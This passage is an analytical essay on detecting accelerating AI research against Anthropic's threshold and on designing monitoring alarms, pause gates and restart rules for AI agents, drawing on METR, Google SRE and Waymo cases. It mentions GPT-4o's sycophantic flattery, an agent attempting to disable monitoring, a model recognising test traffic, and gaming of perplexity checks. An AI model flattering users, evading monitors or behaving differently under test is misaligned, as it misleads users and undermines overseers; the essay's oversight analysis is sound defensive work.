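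The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points during a model's life, such as a set amount of training compute, and for monitoring after release. Trigger points have an advantage if development speeds up. A company that uses compute twice as fast reaches compute-based checks twice as often, while a six-monthly report has to cover twice as much progress.

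### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the acceleration to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress", and automated research, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

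Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress at the old pace in one year. In the company's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each used to triple every year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew 9 times a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81 times (9 × 9) in a year. If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times (3 × 3 × 3) more efficient, which is three years of progress at their old pace.

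The baseline is the fastest pace that was sustained for at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly to research, but the policy sets no minimum duration for the new, faster pace. OpenAI's threshold is stricter in this respect because it requires the faster pace to last several months.

Putting the long average in the baseline is a good design. It reduces noise without adding delay, because the baseline lies in the past. It also gives some protection against the slow drift that makes moving baselines unreliable, because the company can't count months of AI-driven progress as normal. The weakness is that the company has to judge for itself when AI's contribution became significant.

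The words "or expect" matter even more for timing, because they make a convincing forecast enough to meet the threshold. If the company had to observe a doubling, it would need to build several faster models first. If its researchers find in January that the next two models are on course to arrive in half the usual time, the threshold applies in January. However, the policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be in its forecast, and outsiders can't see what the company expects.

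### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, its best models' scores had risen by about 13.6 points a year in a fairly straight line. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

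To express this as a change of pace, Anthropic fitted one slope before a break and another after it. The result depended heavily on where it put the break:

| Break in the trend | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| At Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The choice of break determines whether the company is just under its threshold or far over it. The later break gives a higher figure because it spreads much of the same jump over only two months. Over two months, a one-point error in the final score changes the slope by 6 points a year, or almost 0.4 times the old rate. Choosing the break after seeing the scores also creates the same bias as choosing the best of many test results.

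Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the old trend line and within its normal range. This is weak evidence that the jump was temporary, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and the company calculates its speed-up only from models that set a new record. The record can only rise, so a one-time jump would stay in the trend however ordinary the next few models were. At the old pace, the line would have caught up with Mythos Preview in September, so only a summer without a new record would have shown that the jump was a one-off.

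Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original index, has used a more careful method on other data. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted results that were not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single straight trend from 2023 onward, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. Testing on unused results makes it harder to mistake a conveniently chosen break for a real change in trend. But the test needs results from several models released after the break, so it can't confirm an acceleration in its first few months.

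Epoch AI thinks that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, probably drove that acceleration. If so, progress can speed up for reasons other than automated research. A company should then use the faster of the two lines as its baseline, because the slower one would make the next acceleration look bigger than it was.

### From "not yet" to "plausible"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of July 15. In the public version, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one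 leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased system called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the capability index that summer, about a month of progress. Yet it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the company built Model 2 for internal research and neglected its general skills. If he is right, a general index can fail to show acceleration in the one field the threshold covers.

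METR then spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 employees. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Brinsa give the figures behind that judgment:

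| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other labs | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row is more worrying because METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Adding more models would narrow the first range but might not narrow the second much, since a wrong assumption about task difficulty affects every score.

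Data from unreleased models made the acceleration look more lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone can still be explained by a single step at Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after. The internal models rule out that explanation. METR also dated models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them, which removes the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. A trend based on public releases therefore lags even before averaging, and it makes a company that keeps its best models internal look slower than it is.

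METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was the biggest cause.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much weight this deserves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR does not take payment for its evaluations, but AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

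METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, looked back at the August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July 15 models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after July 15. If the company had been progressing at double speed, it would have made more than seven months of progress at its old pace in that time.

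### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's official position in early November was that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as it wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

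Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the policy's two conditions are met because METR found roughly double the old pace and a large role for AI.

Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a company that acts only when confident of a doubling would not act yet. One that goes by its best estimate, 1.9, would just miss the threshold, and one that acts unless it can rule out a doubling would already have acted. The policy requires only a "plausible" link to automated research but sets no standard of proof for the doubling itself.

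The August statement also used a slightly different measure from the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company compared the speed of its research with and without AI assistance. The threshold applies to the total speed-up, of which AI only has to cause a substantial part. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. The company could then truthfully say that AI had less than doubled its pace, even though it had crossed the threshold.

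The policy's choice of baseline favors Anthropic. METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch, whereas the policy uses the fastest extended pace. If the fastest extended pace was 20% higher than the average, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

Staff reports are less help than they seem. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds this consistent with a doubling of overall progress. She starts from the point that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total, because compute is still growing at its old rate. She then assumes that research needs labor and computing power in equal measure:

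$$\text{research speed} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor}\times\text{compute for experiments}}$$

Under this formula, making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times for the present, because the easiest discoveries are made first and each new one takes more work. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take about a 40-fold increase. A 12-fold increase is therefore enough under Cotra's model but far too little under Anthropic's. The polls don't show which model is right, and METR treated them as very loose evidence because employees voted with emoji.

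Cotra's best support is the word "expect", although she doesn't rest her case on it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A company that measures 1.9 and sees nothing to stop the figure rising has good reason to expect it to reach 2. Anthropic could reply that its forecasts are too uncertain to count as an expectation, and "may imminently" in a share prospectus is a warning rather than a prediction. Even so, a company that thinks it is about to observe a doubling already expects one, which is enough under the policy's wording.

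Anthropic has promised an outside review of any Risk Report that covers models over this threshold if redactions prevent readers of the public version from judging its conclusions. But Anthropic decides whether a model is over the threshold, so the promise doesn't guarantee a review while the company is still deciding, when one would be most useful. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to do a review without waiting for that decision.

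### How far a trailing trend lags

A simple way to measure a sustained pace is to take the rise in the index over the last $W$ months and divide it by the rise that the old pace would have produced. Suppose the pace jumps to $r$ times its old value. After $d$ months, as long as $d$ is no more than $W$, the measured speed-up is

$$R = 1+(r-1)\frac{d}{W}$$

If the pace doubles, a 12-month trend shows a speed-up of 1.5 times after six months and reaches 2 only after twelve. By then the company has made two years of progress at the old pace. Fitting a straight line through all the readings in the window, instead of using only the first and last, makes the trend slower at first and faster later:

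| Months since the pace doubled | Rise over 12 months | Line fitted to 12 months | Rise over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.75 | 1.84 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The table assumes that measurements have no error. In practice, a trend whose true value is exactly 2 will be measured below 2 about half the time, so the company might not act even after a year. And if the pace settles at 1.9 times, the measured trend will reach 2 only because of measurement error, even though two years at that pace add almost 22 months of extra progress.

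A gradual acceleration causes a different problem. Suppose the pace rises steadily, from the old rate in January to double that rate the following January, and keeps rising. The 12-month trend then runs six months behind, because it averages the pace over the past year. When the trend reaches double the old rate in July of the second year, the true pace is already 2.5 times the old rate. If AI research compounds, as Cotra thinks it could, the pace would rise ever faster and the gap would grow.

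In its main analysis, METR avoided most of this lag by fitting a separate slope to the period after October 2025, so that older readings did not dilute it. This works well when there is good reason to choose a particular date, but otherwise it has the same weakness as the two estimates for Mythos Preview.

Requiring a minimum duration also allows more progress before the threshold is met. At five times the trend, the pace in the industry-wide minimum described earlier, a developer would make as much progress in the required three months as the old trend would produce in 15. A pace that extreme is much harder to mistake for noise, so three months may be longer than necessary.

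### Lower triggers, shorter periods and forecasts

A company can reduce the lag by acting at a smaller speed-up or by looking at a shorter period. Suppose the old pace is 15 points a year, and that single models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, partly from measurement error and partly because some models turn out better than others. The options then compare as follows:

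| Speed-up that triggers action | Period | Excess over the old trend that it takes | Delay if the pace doubles | Chance of a false trigger at one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 15 points | 12 months | Less than 1 in 1 million |
| 2 times | 6 months | 7.5 points | 6 months | 0.4% |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 7.5 points | 6 months | 0.4% |
| 2 times | 3 months | 3.75 points | 3 months | 9% |
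| 1.5 times | 6 months | 3.75 points | 3 months | 9% |

Halving the period has the same effect on delay and false triggers as lowering the trigger from 2 to 1.5, because both halve the excess that the company has to see. If the pace settles at 1.7 times its old value, the lower trigger will eventually detect it, while a trigger of 2 probably won't, however short the period. But with the lower trigger, the company also has to act on accelerations that may not justify its strongest safeguards.

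Mythos Preview provides a rough test of these rules. Its 5.8-point excess would have triggered, by itself, both rules with a three-month delay but neither rule with a six-month delay. Those triggers would have been early successes if Mythos Preview was the start of the acceleration that METR later measured, and false triggers if it was not. The scatter may be increasing, since Kinniment and colleagues find that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If the scatter doubled to 4 points, the chance of a false trigger for the middle two rules would rise from 0.4% to about 9%.

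Lower triggers make the most sense when their consequences are lighter. Anthropic's policy says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. At 1.5 times, for example, a company could commission an outside review and start estimating its pace every month, but wait until 2 times to adopt its most expensive security measures. The review would come before the main decision, and a false trigger would take up a few weeks of experts' time.

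Good forecasts could remove the lag altogether. In a review of Anthropic's earlier Risk Report, from February 2026, METR (2026) asked for more leading indicators, meaning evidence that changes before the models do. The report had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the counting of a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to show it. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research speeds up substantially before it is fully automated, which is the situation METR found later in the year.

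By autumn Anthropic was giving METR much better material, including internal training metrics and forecasts for a future model. But experts had failed to predict the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A threshold based only on forecasts could therefore have missed it. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording is safer because either observations or forecasts can trigger the threshold, though an error in either can also trigger it falsely.

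A company can also avoid triggering an inconvenient threshold by changing its definition. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, the last one a week before the date covered by the August report. Companies have good reasons to revise their policies while the field is changing this quickly. But Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold and seemed harmless, any leading lab would find a way to change the threshold or ignore the event. A 12-month trend is especially vulnerable because the definition may change several times before the trend is complete. A company could reduce this problem by calculating the result under both the old and new wording for a year after each change.

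### A limit on perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a threshold based on the level of capability rather than its rate of change. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they want AI labs to agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

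Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at each of $N$ positions, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it 25% has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

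Perplexity is attractive as a statistic because it needs no history, and so has no trailing window or lag. It is also precise, because it averages over many tokens. If the tokens' log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3, a test on 1 million independent tokens measures perplexity to within about 0.3%. A lab could get a reliable reading in a day.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a perplexity limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without improving its text prediction.

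A developer can game the test simply by flattening its model's predictions beforehand. If the correct token gets a probability of 40% instead of 50%, the perplexity rises from 2 to 2.5 and the model looks weaker, although it still ranks the possible next tokens in the same order and the developer can undo the change afterwards. Testing every day for a year would give 2.5 every time. To detect the change, inspectors would need access to the model itself or a second measure that the change does not affect.

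## Combining fast alarms with slow averages

A developer can use different averaging windows for different decisions. It can require a good average over a long window before granting permission, and use averages over shorter windows to decide when to suspend that permission. Software operators already combine windows similarly when deciding whether to wake an engineer or stop releasing new code.

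### Error budgets and burn rates

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in its workbook for engineers who run online services, starts from a service level objective (SLO), a target such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that may fail. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the rate the budget allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. A total failure has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

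Google first explains why simpler alarms work badly. An alarm that compares the last 10 minutes with the 0.1% limit could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its monthly target. Averaging over 36 hours makes alarms more meaningful, but after a total failure the alarm keeps sounding for 36 hours, even if engineers fix the problem in minutes.

An alarm can also wait until the error rate has stayed above the limit for a set time. If that time is an hour, a total failure uses 140% of the month's error budget before the alarm goes off. One good reading also resets the timer, so anyone who can make the system perform well for a moment can keep the alarm from going off. With a required duration of 10 minutes, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never sets it off. The ship-tracking alarm mentioned at the start has the same weakness because it needs three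 high readings in a row.

### Two windows that must agree

Google's recommended design uses three pairs of time windows. An alarm goes off only when the average burn rate over each window in a pair exceeds the same threshold. The alarm is either a page, which calls an engineer immediately, or a ticket, which is a task for the next working day.

| Burn rate both averages must exceed | Long window | Short window | Share of the monthly budget used | Response |
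|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Ticket |

The long window shows that the problem is big enough to matter, and the short window shows that it is still going on. If a service had no errors before and then starts to fail at burn rate $b$, a pair with long window $W$ and limit $B$ goes off after

$$t = W\,\frac{B}{b}$$

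provided that $b$ is greater than $B$. The short window always reaches the limit first, so it adds no delay. For a 99.9% target, the formula gives these times:

| Error rate | 1-hour pair | 6-hour pair | 3-day pair | Budget runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52 seconds | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 4 minutes 19 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 2% | 43 minutes | 1.8 hours | 3.6 hours | 1.5 days |
| 1% | Never | 3.6 hours | 7.2 hours | 3 days |
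| 0.2% | Never | Never | 36 hours | 15 days |

A total failure triggers a page in under a minute. A steady 0.2% error rate takes a day and a half to produce a ticket, which is acceptable because 90% of the error budget is still left.

At that rate, the team has another 13.5 days to fix the problem before the budget runs out. Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* likewise recommends a longer lookback period and a lower threshold for slow problems.

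The short window also ends the alarm about five minutes after the errors stop, instead of an hour later. This suits an alarm that calls an engineer, but it would be dangerous in a gate that lifts pauses automatically. A paused agent takes no actions and therefore produces no errors, so the gate would switch it back on about five minutes after every pause.

For the agent in the running example, a limit of 2% unsafe actions over 30 days gives a budget of 6,000 unsafe actions. Google's burn rates then correspond to limits of 28.8%, 12% and 2%. If the agent's rate jumps from 1% to 5%, the three-day average reaches 2% after 18 hours, compared with 7.5 days for the 30-day average. If it jumps to 50%, the one-hour pair goes off after 34 minutes. The company can still require a 30-day average before it first grants permission, so an agent with an average of 3% would need 11 days without unsafe actions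 to qualify.

The settings need adjusting for other limits. Google points out that a service with a 90% target can never trigger the one-hour page, since even a total failure uses only 1.4% of its budget in an hour.

### When the budget runs out

A team can also block new releases when its budget runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model policy for an online game. If the service has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target. The reasoning is that changes cause roughly 70% of outages. The team must also write an analysis of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

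Such a freeze can last weeks. A 99.9% target allows about 40 minutes of total failure in four weeks. After an hour-long failure, the service stays over budget for about four weeks, until part of that hour drops out of the window, even if nothing else goes wrong. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a drastic last resort and suggests first agreeing to spend more of the team's time on reliability.

A release freeze stops a new model from adding to the problem, but the model that used up the budget keeps running. An AI developer needs a separate rule for restricting or withdrawing that model, and the freeze has to allow a return to an earlier version. The exemption for urgent fixes is a loophole, because a team under pressure could describe almost any release as a safety fix. Thurgood's policy sends disputes to the chief technology officer, but for a powerful AI system, somebody with no stake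 in the release would be a better judge.

### Pausing quickly and restarting slowly

Several of the AI agent proposals described earlier withdraw authority faster than they grant it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has followed a similar pattern. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall filing with the US road safety regulator, seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes under construction on May 18, 2026. The company restricted freeway driving the next day. It started updating the software on June 16 and began to resume freeway operations on June 25, 37 days after the restriction.

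The same filing shows how a restart can come too soon. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in April after six similar entries in Phoenix. It lifted those limits once it introduced some operational fixes. The May entries followed within a month. Pausing quickly limits the damage from one failure, but preventing a repeat depends on the test for restarting.

Using different levels for stopping and restarting also prevents a gate from switching back and forth. Suppose an agent's true unsafe rate is exactly 2%, and the company measures it each day over 10,000 actions. If the agent stops above 2% and restarts below 2%, the measured rate will fall on each side about half of the time by chance, and the gate will switch about 15 times a month. If the measured rate has to fall below 1.5% for a restart, chance will almost never restart the agent, because 1.5% is more than three standard errors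 below its true rate.

Both calculations assume that the company can still measure the agent while it is paused. For example, the company could let the agent propose actions for people to approve, much as Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If an investigation shows that the pause was a mistake, people should be able to lift it without waiting for a new 30-day record.

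### Stopping after one event

Some events are serious enough to justify a pause without waiting for an average. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected possibly impassable water and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its service that day at times and places with a higher risk of such floods. Waymo decided on a recall four days later.

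One event can be strong statistical evidence if it was supposed to be extremely rare. Suppose a company believes that its agent causes a severe harm at most once in 10 million actions, and one occurs within the first 100,000. If the company is right, the chance of that is at most 1%, so the company is probably wrong. If the harm occurs after 10 million actions instead, it could easily be bad luck. Even then, a pause may be sensible until somebody finds the cause, because every copy of an AI system shares the same faults. In Phoenix, for example, five of the six entries happened on one day.

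A company should decide in advance which events trigger a pause, such as an irreversible payment to a stranger or an attempt to disable monitoring. Otherwise it will have to decide at the moment when a pause is most inconvenient.

For very strict limits, even an immediate stop comes too late. A service with a 99.999% target uses up its monthly error budget in 26 seconds of total failure, less time than many monitoring systems take to collect a reading. Google addresses this by releasing changes in stages. If a change goes to 1% of users first, a total failure among them takes 43 minutes to use up the budget.

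California's rules for driverless cars grant permission slowly but allow fast, limited restrictions. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter readiness criteria for permits and a power to clear driverless cars from an area during a public safety incident. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the department can increase penalties step by step for repeated or severe violations, up to revoking a license.

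### Attackers and false alarms

A fast alarm can give anyone who can provoke unsafe actions a way to halt the service. The agent in the running example takes about 417 actions an hour, so an attacker who adds 163 unsafe ones in an hour can push the hourly unsafe-action rate past 28.8% and trigger a page. If a page pauses the agent automatically, a company could use this to shut down a competitor's service with little effort.

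The company can make the attack harder by limiting how much each account contributes to the alarm. With a cap of five unsafe actions per account per hour, the attacker needs at least 33 accounts. The cap could hide a real fault that affects one large customer, so such a customer needs a separate alarm that pauses only its own account. The company can also pause only one tool or one type of request, and fall back on an older version or human approval.

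The company should discount an attack only if it harms nobody except the attacker. Thurgood's policy lets a team carry on with new features if load tests or security testers used up the budget, which makes sense for a game. But if a stranger can persuade an AI agent to empty other people's accounts, the agent has a real weakness, whatever the stranger's motive.

The fast alarm can only take permission away, so an attacker can't use it to get an unsafe system approved. The most an attacker can cause is an unnecessary pause, although this can be serious if, say, a hospital depends on the system.

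Flukes are a bigger problem for services with little traffic. In Google's example, a service has 10 requests an hour and a 99.9% target. One failed request makes the hourly error rate 10%, which is a burn rate of 100 (the chapter mistakenly says 1,000), and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. Google suggests combining related services, retrying failed requests, lowering the target or generating artificial traffic. Artificial traffic can hide a failure that affects only real users, and an AI model may also recognize it as a test.

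### Choosing the window

The best window depends on how much a false pause costs compared with a late one. A simple formula for the expected loss over a year with one real deterioration is

$$\text{loss} = F\times C + h\times D$$

where $F$ is the number of false pauses, $C$ the cost of each, $h$ the harm per day while the problem goes unnoticed, and $D$ the detection delay in days. Lengthening the window reduces $F$ but increases $D$.

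To see how the balance works out, take the agent with a normal unsafe rate of 1% and a limit of 2%. Suppose that pranks and other harmless disturbances cause 12 one-day spikes a year, and that their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 percentage points. A spike pushes the $W$-day average over the limit only if it is larger than $W$ points, which has a probability of $e^{-W/5}$. If the real deterioration is a jump to 5%, the delay is $W/4$ days. The loss is then

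$$12\,C\,e^{-W/5}+\frac{hW}{4}$$

which is smallest at

$$W = 5\ln\left(9.6\,\frac{C}{h}\right)$$

Suppose a false pause costs $100,000. The jump to 5% adds 400 unsafe actions a day. If each is a mistaken refund that costs $25, the harm is $10,000 a day and the best window is about 23 days. If each costs $2,500, the harm is $1 million a day and the formula gives a negative number. The company should then use one day, the shortest window to which the calculation applies.

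| Window | False pauses per year | Delay | Yearly loss, mild harm | Yearly loss, severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.8 | 6 hours | $985,000 | $1.2 million |
| 7 days | 3.0 | 1.8 days | $313,000 | $2.0 million |
| 23 days | 0.1 | 5.8 days | $70,000 | $5.8 million |
| 30 days | 0.03 | 7.5 days | $78,000 | $7.5 million |
| 90 days | Almost 0 | 22.5 days | $225,000 | $22.5 million |

Each doubling of the daily harm shortens the best window by about 3.5 days. A company that monitors both kinds of harm with separate alarms, each with its own best window, loses about $1.3 million a year. If both alarms must use the same window, the best length is about three days, and the loss rises to $2.1 million.

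Most of the remaining loss from severe harm comes from false pauses. If the company can cut the cost of a pause to $10,000, perhaps by requiring human approval instead of shutting down, that loss falls from $1.2 million to about $350,000. The company can then afford to use faster alarms.

The inputs are invented, and a CUSUM alarm would change the numbers. The formula also measures harm in money, which works for refunds but not for deaths. It covers a sudden jump, not an adversary who stays just under the limit.

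### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

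A one-day reading before release would have supported approving the update, because OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. A 30-day average of the same measurements would probably have supported the same decision, with more confidence. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI thinks can favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Following the same users for several weeks might have shown whether they still valued the advice later, which a larger group or repeated tests over a few days could not show.

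A combined rule would have helped only if OpenAI's release process had measured sycophancy, which it didn't. Suppose it had, with a limit halfway between the old rate and the new one. After a full switch to the update, a 30-day average would have reached the limit in 15 days and a six-hour average in three hours. OpenAI itself took two or three days. Each day mattered because, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, which means at least 71 million on an average day.

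The clearest warning came before the release, when some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had reacted positively. Under a gate that is slow to permit release, those doubts would have been a reason to wait. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behavior problems even when the only evidence is proxy measures or human impressions.

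The case also shows that a fast alarm helps little without a fast remedy. If a rollback takes 24 hours, detecting the problem in one minute instead of ten makes little difference. Changing the system instructions helped because it reduced the harm in the meantime.

### The faults that degraded Claude

The three infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 were harder to see. Anthropic found that from August 5 one of them sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. A routine change on August 29 to how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

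Suppose that 5% of normal answers and 15% of misrouted ones were bad, and that the company could accurately grade 10,000 answers a day. The fault would have raised the overall rate of bad answers by only 0.08 percentage points, too little to detect in a one-day reading with a standard error of 0.22 points. After 30 days, on September 4, the average would have been two standard errors above normal, which is suggestive at best. Even the worst hour would not have stood out in an hour's sample, though a full day at that level would have.

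Grouping the answers by server would have made the problem much easier to detect. About 12 of the 80 misrouted answers in each day's sample would have been bad, instead of the expected four. Combining all the traffic hid this increase, and Google warns that monitoring several small services as one can hide problems in the same way.

Counting misrouted requests directly would have been even better. If Anthropic had set a 99.9% target for correct routing, 0.8% would have been a burn rate of 8, and Google's six-hour pair would have paged an engineer after four and a half hours. Without a fix, the four-week budget would have run out after three and a half days. A freeze on changes from August 8 or 9 would have covered the August 25 and 26 deployments that introduced the other two faults, and the August 29 traffic change.

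This is easy to say in hindsight, since nobody can set a target for every possible fault. But the second fault also had an obvious symptom, which was that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. Anthropic has since added a test for that. It also plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, because its existing evaluations missed the damage.

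### Waymo's freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions.

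Waymo reports an average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is 82% fewer than the 3.77 it reports for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The November incidents caused no crashes, so they don't count towards that average. Even if each of the three cars had injured someone, the total would have risen from about 182 injury crashes to 185, and the figure would still round to 82%. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer adds that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from older miles may not reflect how today's cars drive.

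The construction-zone entries that Waymo and the regulator have described in detail fell on only four days between April and November, so an inspection on a random day would almost certainly have found nothing. An inspection on November 5 would have looked alarming, but it could not have shown whether the cause was an isolated mistake or a fault the company had failed to fix. The department's case depended on repeated entries, which it said had continued "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions".

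A combined rule would have produced roughly what California did. Repeated entries after a supposed fix would trigger a pause on freeways, while the long record would support continued service on ordinary streets, where Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week. Stopping that service too could have led to more deaths or injuries. If human drivers with the average crash rate had replaced the cars, there would have been about three more injury crashes per million miles. No similar figure is available for freeways, so the freeway ban's effect on safety is unclear.

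Waymo has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to the freeways. This evidence should be counted in encounters rather than miles, because most miles include neither. If the department wanted to be confident that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, the earlier $3/n$ rule implies that Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closures and no entries. Test drives with specialists on board could supply some of these encounters with less risk to road workers.
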